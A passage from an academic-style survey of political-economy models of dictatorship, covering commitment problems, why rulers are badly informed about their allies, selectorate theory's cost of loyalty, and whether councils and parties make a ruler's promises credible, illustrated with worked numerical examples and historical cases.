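Earlier models did not produce this result because in them a revolt always succeeds when the opposition can threaten one. A ruler who is certain to lose a fight will accept almost any deal. In Paine's model, the revolt sometimes fails, which is more realistic and gives the ruler a reason to fight while he is still strong.

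Paine finds that allies may also revolt against a ruler who is willing to share power. If they were sure that he would share it the next time they threatened him, they might accept a temporary payment now and wait. The ruler would then have no need to share today, and he could delay again the next time. But if the allies thought he would never share, they would revolt at once. Neither side can settle on a predictable course, so the ruler sometimes delays sharing, and the allies sometimes respond by revolting.

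Shifting power can also make peace possible. In an extension of the model, the ruler occasionally gets a chance to take back what he has conceded, but he gets fewer chances when his allies are stronger. Without that strength to protect them, the allies may reject any deal.

### Why some dictators last for decades

Svolik argues that long-serving dictators such as Fidel Castro, who ruled Cuba for half a century, could stay in power without believable promises once they had eliminated the threat from their allies and no longer depended on their trust. In the example with six power grabs, 18 out of 100 rulers survive all six, and after that their allies can't remove them. Svolik expects such rulers to lose power in ways that have little to do with their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi.

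Other rulers, such as Houphouët-Boigny, are strong from the start. Meng and colleagues, drawing on Geddes and her co-authors, add rulers whose fellow plotters had no party behind them or held only junior ranks in the army. Such allies are too divided to threaten a coup, so the ruler can take what he likes without first promising them anything.

Even strong allies may fail to act together. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why coalitions that could stop a dictator's power grabs often don't. One plausible reason is free riding. Every general would benefit if someone stopped the ruler, but each would rather let another risk execution, and the more generals there are, the easier it is to leave the job to others. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that allies who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares power widely.

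A ruler who refuses to share power can also last a long time before he falls, because keeping his rivals as weak as possible may delay the eventual conflict. Some dictators do make promises that their allies can believe. Magaloni argues that a ruling party can support such promises if it really controls access to office and its members expect it to last.

These answers are reasonable, but together they make it too easy to fit the commitment explanation to almost any outcome after the fact. If a ruler falls early, one can say that his allies struck while they could, and if he lasts, that they were too weak, too divided or sufficiently well protected. Even a finding that coups become rarer the longer a ruler stays in office would not settle the matter, because the same pattern would appear if inept rulers fell first.

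A fairer test would measure the allies' strength when the ruler takes power, using facts such as their military rank and whether their party existed before the takeover. If the commitment explanation is right, a ruler with strong and united allies should either give them real power or run a high risk of an early coup, however shrewd he is. A ruler with weak allies should be fairly safe from them without sharing power, even if he judges people poorly.

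## How badly informed are dictators about their own allies?

A new ruler can count his allies' troops, but learning what the allies think of him is much harder because they have good reasons to hide it. Some of his ignorance may be misjudgment that a better analyst could correct, and some may come from the same distrust that keeps his allies from believing his promises.

### Why fear makes praise unreliable

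The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in 1998. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him, so the less he knows what they really think. His chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* gives the example of Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else and often entered musical contests as emperor. A ruler can make people applaud but can't find out whether they mean it. Wintrobe concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid.

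In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) accept that fear hides discontent but show that this doesn't always make a ruler less safe. A repressive regime can also call out its security forces more easily. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition can see how popular the ruler is. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler, and the more repressive the regime, the more often they cheer an unpopular one too. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not already called out his forces.

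Suppose the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular, and the opposition challenges him whenever it puts the chance that he is unpopular above 20 percent. With invented figures for three regimes, this is what follows after a crowd has cheered him:

| Regime | Chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Value of office left after paying for the forces | Result |
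|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 20% | The opposition believes the cheers and stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 40% | The ruler gambles on the cheers, and 43% of the time he falls |
| Harsh | 90% | 43% | 80% | The ruler ignores the cheers, calls out his forces and survives |

The moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger after hearing cheers. A mild ruler who is unpopular will usually hear jeers instead, and will have to call out forces he barely has the resources to use.

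In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, and was visibly shocked when it jeered. He and his wife were executed four days later. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, add that he apparently overestimated his support in the army and the security services. Generals' oaths of loyalty are no more informative than a crowd's cheers. If disloyal generals are as certain to swear as loyal ones, the ruler cannot use the oath to tell them apart.

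### How one officer can start a collapse

Preference falsification means publicly stating a view one doesn't privately hold, usually out of fear. The economist Timur Kuran used it to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. Kuran (1989) notes that the Shah of Iran's fall surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who had organised the revolution from exile. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

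In Kuran's account, people differ in how much they dislike pretending, so they also differ in how many others must speak out before they will. That number is a person's threshold. Slee (2012) explains in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that very small differences in thresholds can produce very different results.

Suppose five officers command the troops around a capital, and all of them privately want the ruler gone. Officers A and B will each defect once one other officer has. C is waiting for two others, D for three and E for four. Nobody will go first, so all five appear loyal to the ruler. Then he passes A over for promotion, and A becomes angry enough to defect alone. B follows him, then C, D and E, and by evening nobody is left to defend the palace.

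Only A's threshold has changed, from one to zero, which lowers the average from 2.2 to 2.0. If C had been waiting for three others, the rebellion would have stopped at A and B. Even a ruler who knew that all five officers disliked him could not tell from that whether he was about to fall.

The officers are badly informed too. A and B could have defected together months earlier if either had dared to ask the other. Fear therefore protects the ruler as long as it keeps his enemies from discovering one another, but it also hides how little it would take to bring him down. Kuran's theory explains why such collapses are surprising, but it is hard to test on a single case because people's thresholds usually become visible only after they act.

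### What subordinates leave out

A ruler's information about his allies comes from people whose careers depend on him. If he rewards good news, they will send him more of it. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), Egorov and Sonin write that before the 2022 invasion, Vladimir Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts who didn't fully support the war. They call the evidence about his decision-making anecdotal, but it suggests he was badly informed partly because he didn't want to hear warnings.

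Independent sources of information would help, but they also create risks. A free press can show a ruler which officials are failing, but it also exposes his own failures to everyone else. Egorov and Sonin, with Sergei Guriev, found that dictatorships with more oil have less media freedom, and they argue that this is because an oil-rich ruler loses less by being poorly informed. A ruler who relies on a secret service instead has to share power and money with the people who run it.

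The ruler could set up a second agency to check the first. Suppose 10 of his 200 officers are plotting. An agency that catches nine out of ten plotters but accuses one in ten loyal officers will name 28 men, 19 of them innocent. If a second agency is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 10 names will appear on both lists, and about 8 of those men will be guilty. But if both agencies rely on the same gossip, or know whom the ruler already suspects, they will accuse the same innocent men, and appearing on both lists will be little evidence of guilt.

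Loyal officers also have things to hide. A colonel who once dined with a man now under suspicion may be safer keeping quiet about it, even if they talked only about football. Plotters keep quiet about their dinners too, so the ruler cannot tell an innocent secret from a dangerous one. If the ruler learns of the colonel's dinner from someone else, the colonel will look guilty for having hidden it.

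### How much loyalty is feigned

Researchers can't easily ask a dictator's ministers for their private opinions, but can study what officials say in public. Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, analysed more than 1,000 annual addresses that Russian governors gave to their legislatures between 2007 and 2023. Governors made their speeches more political after the authorities arrested other officials, and they closely followed changes in Putin's popularity. Their private opinions are unlikely to have shifted with each arrest, so at least some of this rhetoric was probably a response to danger. The study doesn't show how many governors were insincere.

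Baturo, Khokhlov and Tolstrup (2025) found in *Playing the Sycophant Card* that officials who flattered the autocrat they served tended to be rewarded. Such rewards attract insincere flatterers as well as sincere ones. Still, a summary of the research, *Putin's 'yes men'*, suggests that lying makes people uncomfortable, so some people won't flatter a ruler unless repression is as extreme as it was in 1937–38. A ruler may therefore learn something from an official's silence, though it may only mean that the official is honest.

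Even after intense indoctrination, dictators can't be sure which officials are loyal. The Loop's *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats* describes evidence that East German officials hid their true views. In normal times, opportunists behaved much like believers, so the regime could not know whether its indoctrination had worked.

The clearest numbers come from surveys of ordinary citizens. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* compares direct questions about support for the Chinese Communist Party with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If that half agrees with 2.6 statements on average and the other half with 2.0, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive one. More than 90 percent of respondents supported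 the party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did in the list experiments, and even that may be too high.

Ministers and generals might differ from citizens in either direction, because they gain more from the regime but also have more to lose by admitting doubts. A ruler could use the method to estimate roughly how many of his colonels were disaffected, but not which ones, and he would learn almost nothing about a group as small as a five-member junta.

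### Why a competent deputy is harder to trust

Appointing better deputies may not help a ruler, because a deputy who is good at recognising danger also knows when to change sides. In a model that Egorov and Sonin first published in 2011 and simplify in their survey, a dictator relies on a deputy to tell him whether a plot is strong or weak. A weak plot always fails, while a strong one succeeds only if the deputy joins it. The deputy always recognises a strong plot but may mistake a weak one for a strong one, and more competent deputies make this mistake less often.

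If the deputy joins a plot that turns out to be weak, the dictator survives to punish him. He will therefore join only for a bribe larger than

θ/(1 − θ) × c × (1 − λ),

where θ is the probability that a plot is weak, c is the cost of the punishment to the deputy, and λ is the probability that he recognises a weak plot. Suppose half of all plots are weak and the punishment costs him 100. A mediocre deputy who recognises only half of the weak plots won't join for less than 50, because he might be backing the losing side. A competent deputy who recognises nine out of ten will join for anything above 10.

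The dictator would like to threaten the competent deputy with a punishment severe enough to keep him loyal in every case. But he can't punish anyone after he has been overthrown, and the deputy can't credibly promise to stay loyal when he knows that the plot will win. Because of this commitment failure, the ruler here chooses to be badly informed. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) also tries to explain why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates, but he focuses on the subordinates' alternatives to serving the current ruler.

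Shih, Zhang and Liu reach the opposite conclusion in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*. In their model, some threats will destroy the regime unless a highly skilled deputy deals with them. A dictator who faces such threats and can purge his deputies always prefers a competent one. He can't tell how skilled a deputy is until the deputy has handled a crisis, and he dismisses those who prove mediocre. A skilled deputy gains followers, inside knowledge and a reputation among other leaders with each crisis he resolves. At first the deputy is too weak to threaten the dictator, and after enough crises he is certain to win a fight. Either man may strike in the period between, when neither can be sure of winning.

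A deputy who could overthrow the dictator may leave him in place, and the dictator may spare the deputy, if each needs the other to handle a different kind of threat.

The two models conflict partly because they define competence differently. Egorov and Sonin define it as the ability to judge how strong a plot is, while Shih and his co-authors define it as the ability to save the regime from a crisis. A general might be excellent at fighting invaders but bad at judging which faction will win in the capital. A ruler would want to keep that general and would worry more about a clever intelligence chief.

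The evidence Egorov and Sonin review suggests that how much rulers favour loyalty over competence depends on the kind of threat they face. In a study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army, Mattingly found that when the regime's concerns moved from foreign to domestic threats, it favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre people. Victor Shih later described Mao's appointments in his last years as a "coalition of the weak". But Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that after Mao the Communist Party avoided this trade-off by rotating and promoting officials within the party, so rulers don't always have to give up competence to get loyalty.

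Egorov and Sonin argue in their paper on Putin that the problem gets worse over a ruler's career. A dictator who has repressed his opponents has more to fear if he falls, so he chooses more loyal and less perceptive advisers and ends up in an "informational bubble". They argue that a new ruler may well have brilliant people around him. Ceaușescu and Putin had both led their countries for more than two decades when they made the mistakes described here. A ruler who falls in his first year is less likely to have been misled by yes-men he chose himself. The people around him are often fellow plotters whom he can't yet replace, and some of them are capable enough to overthrow him.

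### What better analysis could cure

Some of a ruler's ignorance is misjudgment. He may ignore accurate warnings, or treat reports from two agencies as independent when the agencies have copied each other. A careful analyst could correct these errors. But no analyst can tell which generals are loyal from an oath that all of them would swear. Human spies and AI surveillance alike would have to find something that loyal and disloyal generals do differently, such as moving money or meeting in secret.

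Allies hide other information because of what the ruler would do with it. Suppose a new command would satisfy a discontented general, and the ruler would lose 20 by granting it. If the general keeps quiet, there is a one in four chance that he will join a coup in which the ruler would lose 200, an expected loss of 50. The ruler would rather grant the command than take that risk. But once the general has admitted his discontent, the ruler can arrest him and lose only 5. The general knows this, so he says he is happy, and the ruler's expected loss remains 50.

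The ruler doesn't know what the general wants, probably because the general doesn't trust him not to use the answer against him. An analyst might still detect the general's discontent, and the ruler could then save himself by arresting him. But the other generals would learn to hide their feelings better, or to strike sooner. The analysis would have helped the ruler against one general, but it wouldn't have made a deal possible with any of them.

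A believable promise not to punish honesty would not reveal everything either, because contented generals might pretend to be discontented to get a better command. But it would remove one strong reason for silence. Officials have less reason to hide bad news if they expect a comfortable retirement rather than prison. Shih and his co-authors find that credible guarantees for ousted officials reduce conflict, and they suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous retirement benefits, which even purged officials received, may have helped keep China's leadership relatively stable.

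## Is staying in power a problem a ruler can learn to solve?

A ruler who can't find out what his allies think might still be able to work out how much he must pay to keep them. Selectorate theory is the strongest case that he can. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. They argue that a dictator can survive governing badly as long as he satisfies the few people he depends on, which is surprisingly cheap to do.

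### What a supporter's loyalty costs

The theory describes any government with three numbers: the size of the selectorate, or possible supporters (S); the size of the winning coalition the ruler currently needs (W); and the government's revenue (R). Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues write in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) that people in an autocracy usually belong to the selectorate because of a position such as military rank or ruling-party membership.

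Suppose R is 100 million, S is 1,000 and W is 50. A challenger needs 50 backers of his own, including at least one from the ruler's coalition. The most he can promise them is the whole revenue, which comes to R/W, or 2 million each. But once in power he will fill his coalition with the people who suit him best, and a man who defects to him can't know whether he will be one of them. If every member of the selectorate is equally likely to be chosen, the defector's chance is W/S, or one in twenty. The promise is therefore worth

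W/S × R/W = R/S,

which is 100,000. A supporter who stays with the ruler already has his place, so 100,000 is enough to keep him loyal. The ruler spends 5 million on his 50 supporters and keeps R(1 − W/S), or 95 million. Gehlbach and colleagues present this one-period version as a simplification of the full theory.

The cost of loyalty depends on how easily the ruler can replace his supporters. If only ten senior officers could serve in the coalition and he needed six of them, a defector would have a 60 percent chance of keeping his place under the challenger. The ruler would have to pay each of his six supporters 10 million, and would keep only 40 million of the same 100 million in revenue.

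The size of the coalition also affects what a ruler spends money on. In an example from the 2002 article, a leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each $100 instead. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they would prefer the public good. A dictator with a small coalition can therefore neglect schools and roads without losing the supporters who keep him in office.

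### Why a rival cannot outbid him

The ruler keeps his 95 million only because his challenger cannot make a binding promise. If the challenger could sign an enforceable contract guaranteeing 50 named backers their places, his promise of 2 million to each would be worth the full 2 million. The ruler would have to match it and would have nothing left.

In the one-period version, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, backers oddly trust the challenger's promise about how much he will pay but not about whom he will pay. In the full theory, the contest repeats year after year, and a successful challenger does reward his backers at first. According to Growth Lab's talk on the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a rival can invite backers to "rob the palace blind" now but can't commit to keeping them later.

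Suppose the 50 supporters value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, and the ruler pays each of them z a year. Staying loyal is then worth 10z. Defecting is worth 2 million now, plus a one in twenty chance of receiving z in every later year, or 0.45z. To keep his supporters, the ruler needs

10z ≥ 2 million + 0.45z,

so he must pay each of them about 209,000. He still keeps nearly 90 million a year. But if they valued each year's income at only half of the previous year's, he would have to pay them about 1.03 million each and would keep less than half of the revenue. Supporters are cheap only if they expect to hold their places for a long time and care about the future.

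### Why a new ruler pays more

In the theory, affinity is any reason other than money that a ruler and a supporter suit each other, such as friendship, a shared ideology or a common home town. An established ruler has already chosen his supporters, so they know his affinities. Nobody knows a challenger's affinities until he is in office, so his backers can't be sure of their places.

A new ruler was recently a challenger himself and hasn't yet chosen a permanent coalition, so the men who put him in office may be in almost as much danger from him as from the next challenger. The commitment failure that protects an established ruler therefore threatens a new one. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) say that a leader gains the advantage of loyalty only after he has reshuffled his supporters.

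Zeilberger (2024) shows in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* that if supporters are as unsure of the ruler as of his rival, the ruler must match the rival's best offer, and his surplus falls to zero. One of her examples is the Derg, the military council that ruled Ethiopia in the 1970s, whose factions jailed and executed one another until almost all its chief founders were casualties.

Most new rulers are probably somewhere between complete trust and Zeilberger's extreme. In the one-period example, a supporter who has only some chance of keeping his place will want 100,000 divided by that chance:

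| Chance that the ruler keeps a supporter | Pay that matches the rival's offer | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 95 million |
| 50% | 200,000 | 90 million |
| 25% | 400,000 | 80 million |
| 10% | 1 million | 50 million |
| 5% | 2 million | Nothing |

Zeilberger suggests that supporters may even tolerate purges, because survivors can demand more. But in this example a supporter's expected income is 100,000 in every row, so the survivors' gains come entirely from the supporters who are purged.

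The original theory assumed that a ruler discovers his affinities as soon as he takes office. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, assume instead that he learns gradually. He assures all his supporters that he likes them until the moment he dismisses them, and they behave in whatever way they think will please him. Let a₀ be the share of his first supporters who suit him, and q the chance that he recognises an unsuitable one in any given year. A supporter who has lasted t years is then suitable with probability

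a₀ / (a₀ + (1 − a₀)(1 − q)ᵗ).

His risk of dismissal in the coming year is q times the probability that he is unsuitable. If a₀ and q are both one half, the risk is 25 percent in the first year, 17 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and 3 percent in the fifth.

A ruler who was a better judge of people would still face this early danger. If an adviser could identify every unsuitable supporter at once, a supporter's risk of dismissal would be 50 percent in the first year and zero after that. The ruler would be safe sooner if he survived the first year, but his supporters would have more reason to abandon him before the dismissals began.

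Melnick and colleagues give two examples of early reshuffles. Two of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in 1959 were out by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Kim Jong-un removed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, about a year after consolidating power, although Jang had helped him get it. Both rulers survived, so the cases show that new rulers drop early backers but not that doing so brings them down. Kim may also have removed Jang because he feared him. The theory gives every member of the coalition equal weight, so it can't easily separate fear from dislike.

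Supporters also demand more if they doubt the ruler will last. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply this to illness, since a dying ruler can't promise years of future rewards. In the repeated example, if the ruler has a one in four chance of dying each year and his rival is healthy, the ruler must pay each supporter about 680,000 instead of 209,000. This ignores anything the supporters might get from a successor. A healthy ruler has the same problem if everyone expects him to fall, and that expectation can itself weaken him.

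Survival rates fit this picture of early danger. On average, autocrats last about twice as long in office as democratic leaders, and the gap is much wider for autocrats who survive the first year or so (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*).

### Turning the theory into rules

*The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular account of the theory, reduces it to five rules, four of which correspond directly to parts of the formula. Under these four, a ruler should depend on as few people as possible (a low W), have many possible replacements for them (a high S), raise as much revenue as he can without causing a revolt or a recession (a high R), and pay his supporters just enough to keep them loyal (R/S).

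These rules are easy to learn but much harder for a new ruler to follow. The formula compares governments that already have different values of W and S, but it doesn't show how a ruler could safely change those values while his current supporters are watching.

Suppose the ruler who pays 50 supporters 209,000 each decides he needs only 25. By the same calculation, he would then pay each of the 25 about 409,000. But until he reveals whom he will drop, each of the 50 has an even chance of getting 409,000 or nothing, which is worth about 205,000, so all of them would do slightly better by stopping him and keeping their 209,000. If he names the people he will drop in advance, he makes enemies of 25 supporters while they still hold their posts.

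Members of a medium-sized coalition have particular reason to want its size to change. With the same revenue and selectorate, the ruler would pay each supporter 209,000 in a coalition of 50, about 36,000 in a coalition of 500, and 100,000 if he needed all 1,000. With 500 supporters, he has to divide the rewards among many people but can still keep more than 80 million for himself. Those supporters would gain if the coalition became much larger, or if it became much smaller and they stayed in it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) therefore expect medium-sized coalitions to be short-lived.

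*Coups* (2025), an extension of the theory, adds that a coup is more likely when the coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off, so small coalitions can be at risk as well as medium-sized ones. This complicates the advice to depend on as few people as possible. A ruler who starts with a broad coalition may have to pass through the most dangerous sizes to reach a safer one.

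### How well the theory has held up

The 2003 book tested the theory mainly on how governments perform. It reported that larger winning coalitions went with better results on measures such as economic growth, civil liberties and public health, even after controlling for democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that the book's analysis had not properly controlled for democracy.

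The measure of W was built from common measures of democracy, so the two were closely correlated. The regressions included only the part of democracy that W and S couldn't predict, rather than democracy itself. This credited W with everything it and democracy had in common, exactly as if democracy had been left out. When Clarke and Stone put democracy and national income back in, the estimated effect of W on government spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47. Of the 70 estimates they rechecked, 28 were no longer statistically significant, and another five were significant but had the opposite sign.

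The authors replied that they used this method because democracy is partly a result of W. Clarke and Stone answered that ordinary regression can deal with this unless the errors in the two equations are correlated, in which case the authors' method doesn't help either. Clarke and Stone accepted that the theory might still be right and the data too poor to show it.

Their results undermine the evidence that W explains how well countries are governed, but they don't directly test whether a ruler who pays supporters R/S stays in office. To test that or use the formula, someone would have to know S, and the book's data allowed only three values for S and five for W. In a new military regime, for instance, the selectorate might be 1,000 officers or the ten who command troops near the capital. With a revenue of 100 million, the price of a supporter's loyalty is 100,000 in the first case and 10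 million in the second. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson also questioned how well the theory fits autocracies in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015).

Melnick and colleagues used a newer measure of W and data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. As they had predicted, leaders provided less the longer they stayed in office, and a larger share of what they provided went to insiders. But the effect was small. Total rewards fell by about 0.13 standard deviations between a leader's first and tenth years, while moving from a fairly small to a fairly large coalition raised them by about one standard deviation.

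This offers only limited support for the idea that new rulers have to pay more. The data include democracies, and they measure private rewards by corruption in the public sector, not by what rulers paid their generals. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself over time, only the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained significant.

*Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (Gilli and Li, 2019) offers a different reason why a ruler might get worse. In its model, a bad ruler has reason to govern well only while his supporters are unsure what he is like, because they might mistake him for a good ruler. Once they know he is bad, he gains nothing by governing well.

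Judging rulers by the coups that happen is difficult for another reason. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in their 2022 article that rulers who see a coup coming usually act first, for example by purging disloyal supporters. They found that the estimated risk of a coup or revolt predicted changes in a country's institutions at least as well as actual coups and revolts did. Their book *Anticipating Instability* develops this argument at length.

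If they are right, most of the coups that go ahead will have been hard to foresee. Imagine 100 plots, of which 60 leave visible signs and 40 don't. If rulers stop 50 of the visible plots and none of the hidden ones, 50 plots will go ahead, 40 of them hidden. Someone who studied only those 50 might conclude that dictators are bad at spotting danger, although they stopped five out of six of the plots they could have seen.

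### What a supporter can enforce

Meng, Paine and Powell object that the ruler in the model shares only money with his supporters, not power. His supporters can therefore only threaten to leave, and the model makes leaving easy. A ruler with exactly 50 supporters falls as soon as one of them joins a challenger who has 49 other backers. The challenger can easily find those 49, because people outside the coalition receive no private rewards and will join for any payment. The model includes no fighting and no punishment for backing the losing side.

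Suppose instead that a challenge has only an even chance of success, and that a defector who fails suffers a punishment as bad for him as losing 500,000. In the one-period example, defecting is then worth 0.5 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 500,000, or −200,000. The ruler could stop paying his supporters, and they would still be better off staying.

For other allies, R/S is far too low. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist, points out that members of a small coalition often owe their position to seniority or competence and may keep it when the ruler falls. If any new ruler would need a certain general's brigade, that general might have an 80 percent chance of keeping his place. The challenger's promise of 2 million would then be worth 1.6 million to him, sixteen times what it is worth to an easily replaced courtier. The formula is therefore least accurate for the men most able to carry out a coup.

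The ruler in the example could easily afford 1.6 million for one general. But the general would also have to believe that the ruler would keep paying him once another brigade could do the same job.

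## Do parties and legislatures make a dictator's promises believable?

A general who fears that the ruler will stop paying him can threaten to withdraw his support, but the threat is weak unless the other generals would withdraw theirs too. Many scholars argue that councils, legislatures and parties help a ruler's allies act together, which makes his promises easier to believe. Others doubt that these bodies add anything to the power their members already have.

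### Why each ally needs to see how the others are treated

The economist Roger Myerson published a version of the argument in 2008, and Gehlbach and colleagues give a small model of it with one ruler and two notables, or powerful supporters. The ruler faces two crises in a row. He is sure to survive a crisis if both notables help him, has a smaller chance if only one does, and falls if neither does. He can pay them only between the two crises, after they have already helped him once.

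Suppose that helping in a crisis costs a notable 1. If the ruler survives both crises, each notable gains 1.5 and the ruler gains 1.1. With only one helper, the ruler's chance of surviving a crisis is 0.6. Helping twice costs a notable 2 and gains him 1.5, so he needs a wage of 0.5 to break even. A ruler who pays both notables this wage keeps 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1.

The ruler does better if he secretly cheats one of the two notables. The cheated notable stops helping, but the other has been paid, doesn't know about the cheating, and still helps. The ruler's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.16. Both notables can foresee this, so neither trusts him to pay. They don't help in the first crisis, and he falls, although he would have been better off if he could have committed to paying both.

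Now suppose the notables sit on a council where each can see what the other has received. If the ruler cheats one, the other expects to face the second crisis alone. Helping alone is worth 0.6 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.1 to him, so he stops helping too. The ruler therefore gains nothing by cheating, and he pays them both. The council needs no authority over money or troops, because it works by preventing the ruler from cheating one notable without the other knowing.

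The result depends on how well the ruler could manage with one helper:

| Ruler's chance with one helper | Without a council | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | He pays both, because cheating one would bring him only 0.05 | He pays both |
| 0.6 | He would cheat one | He pays both |
| 0.7 | He would pay neither | He would pay neither |

A ruler whose chance is below about 0.55 needs both notables so badly that they can believe his promises without a council. When the chance is above about 0.67, a notable gains by helping in the second crisis, even alone and unpaid, so he can't punish the ruler by staying at home. A council would show him that the ruler had cheated, but he would help anyway.

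Such a strong ruler has no use for the council, but he isn't necessarily safe. In this example the notables know that he will never pay them, so they abandon him in the first crisis. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that very strong rulers may face further commitment problems.

A ruler in the middle range who could call a council but doesn't think of it has misjudged his situation, and a good adviser could save him. But the adviser would have to know roughly how the ruler would fare with only half his supporters. The council would also increase the threat to the ruler, since notables who can agree to stop helping him can also agree on a coup.

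A notable who sees his colleague cheated stops helping only because he expects the colleague to stop. If each expected the other to help in the second crisis, both would gain 0.5 by helping, and the ruler could cheat them openly.

### What a council reveals about money

Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, put less weight on shared expectations. They argue that because the stakes of a rebellion are so high, allies look mainly at hard facts, such as how power is divided. They think a council is useful mostly because it gives allies regular chances to check whether the ruler is hiding income from them.

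Suppose a government earns 100 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and one year in five is bad. The ruler has promised his allies 40 in every good year, but they can't see the accounts, so he could keep everything and claim the year was bad. To deter him, they must rebel whenever he fails to pay, even if he has nothing. If half of all rebellions succeed, an honest ruler has a one in ten chance of losing power each year.

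That risk makes honesty less attractive, because the ruler has less future income to lose. If he values each year's income at 65 percent of the previous year's, staying in power after this year is worth about 75 to him. Cheating gains him 40 now but carries an even chance of losing the 75, an expected loss of about 38, so he cheats.

If a council lets the allies see the accounts, they no longer have to rebel in bad years. The ruler's future is then worth about 89. Cheating would gain him 40 but carries an expected loss of about 45, so he pays. If rebellions succeed only one time in five, the expected loss falls to about 18, and he gains by taking the 40 even though the council can see it. Boix and Svolik therefore expect institutions to support a ruler's promises only as long as his allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

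Their main example is the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. It led collectively from 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, by which time Stalin was too strong for his colleagues to remove. Its formal rules stayed almost the same, but Stalin made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records. Between 1950 and 1952, when his health was failing and he was often away from Moscow, the other members began to meet regularly again, about 40 times a year, with agendas and committees.

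This history fits Boix and Svolik's theory well, but it also fits the view that the rules mattered very little. The Politburo's members followed the rules when power was fairly evenly spread, and Stalin ignored them when it wasn't.

### How a party can offer a future

Magaloni argues that a ruler has no reason to reward an ally who doesn't conspire, because that ally is harmless. An ally who does conspire may become strong enough to be worth buying off, but he may then prefer to take power himself. In her account, the ruler can escape this problem by giving a party control over who becomes a minister, governor or legislator. Members who wait their turn can then expect better posts later without depending on the ruler's goodwill.

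Suppose a colonel values a conspiracy at 30, and the party offers posts worth 10 a year. He has an even chance of holding one in any year, so he can expect 5 a year. Loyalty is worth 50 to him if he thinks the party will last ten more years, so he stays loyal, but only 20 if he thinks it will collapse in four, in which case he conspires. Magaloni adds that heavy purging also makes the party's promises less believable.

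She also explains why dictators hold elections they are sure to win. Even if only one party may compete, regular elections oblige the ruler to hand out posts at fixed intervals. If several parties may compete, an unhappy minister can leave and run against the ruler, which is less dangerous than a coup. That option gives the minister bargaining power. Cancelling the elections would be risky for the ruler because it would harm many members of his own party at once.

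Mexico is the standard example of a party making such promises believable. In 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles brought the country's rival revolutionary commanders into one party, later known as the PRI. Magaloni attributes his success to his believable promise not to seek re-election. The party replaced the president every six years for most of the next seven decades, so ambitious men had a reason to wait their turn.

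### What the survival records show

Magaloni compared the world's dictatorships between 1950 and 2000. She counted a regime as single-party if one party held every seat in the legislature, as hegemonic-party if other parties also held seats, and as military if the head of government was a serving officer.

| Type of regime | Still in place after 10 years | Time until half had ended |
|---|---|---|
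| Single-party | 95% | About 30 years |
| Hegemonic-party | About 75% | About 20 years |
| Military | Under 10% | 5 years |

These are simple survival curves, which don't adjust for wealth, region or anything else. Magaloni's figures on year-to-year changes also suggest a smaller gap. In an average year, 95 percent of single-party regimes and almost 90 percent of military ones kept the same form. If those rates held constant, about 60 percent of single-party regimes and 33 percent of military ones would last ten years.

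Her definitions may also favour parties. A general who stays in power long enough to leave the army and fill a legislature with his supporters is no longer classed as a military ruler, but is placed in one of the more durable groups. He may have built the party because he had survived, not the other way round.

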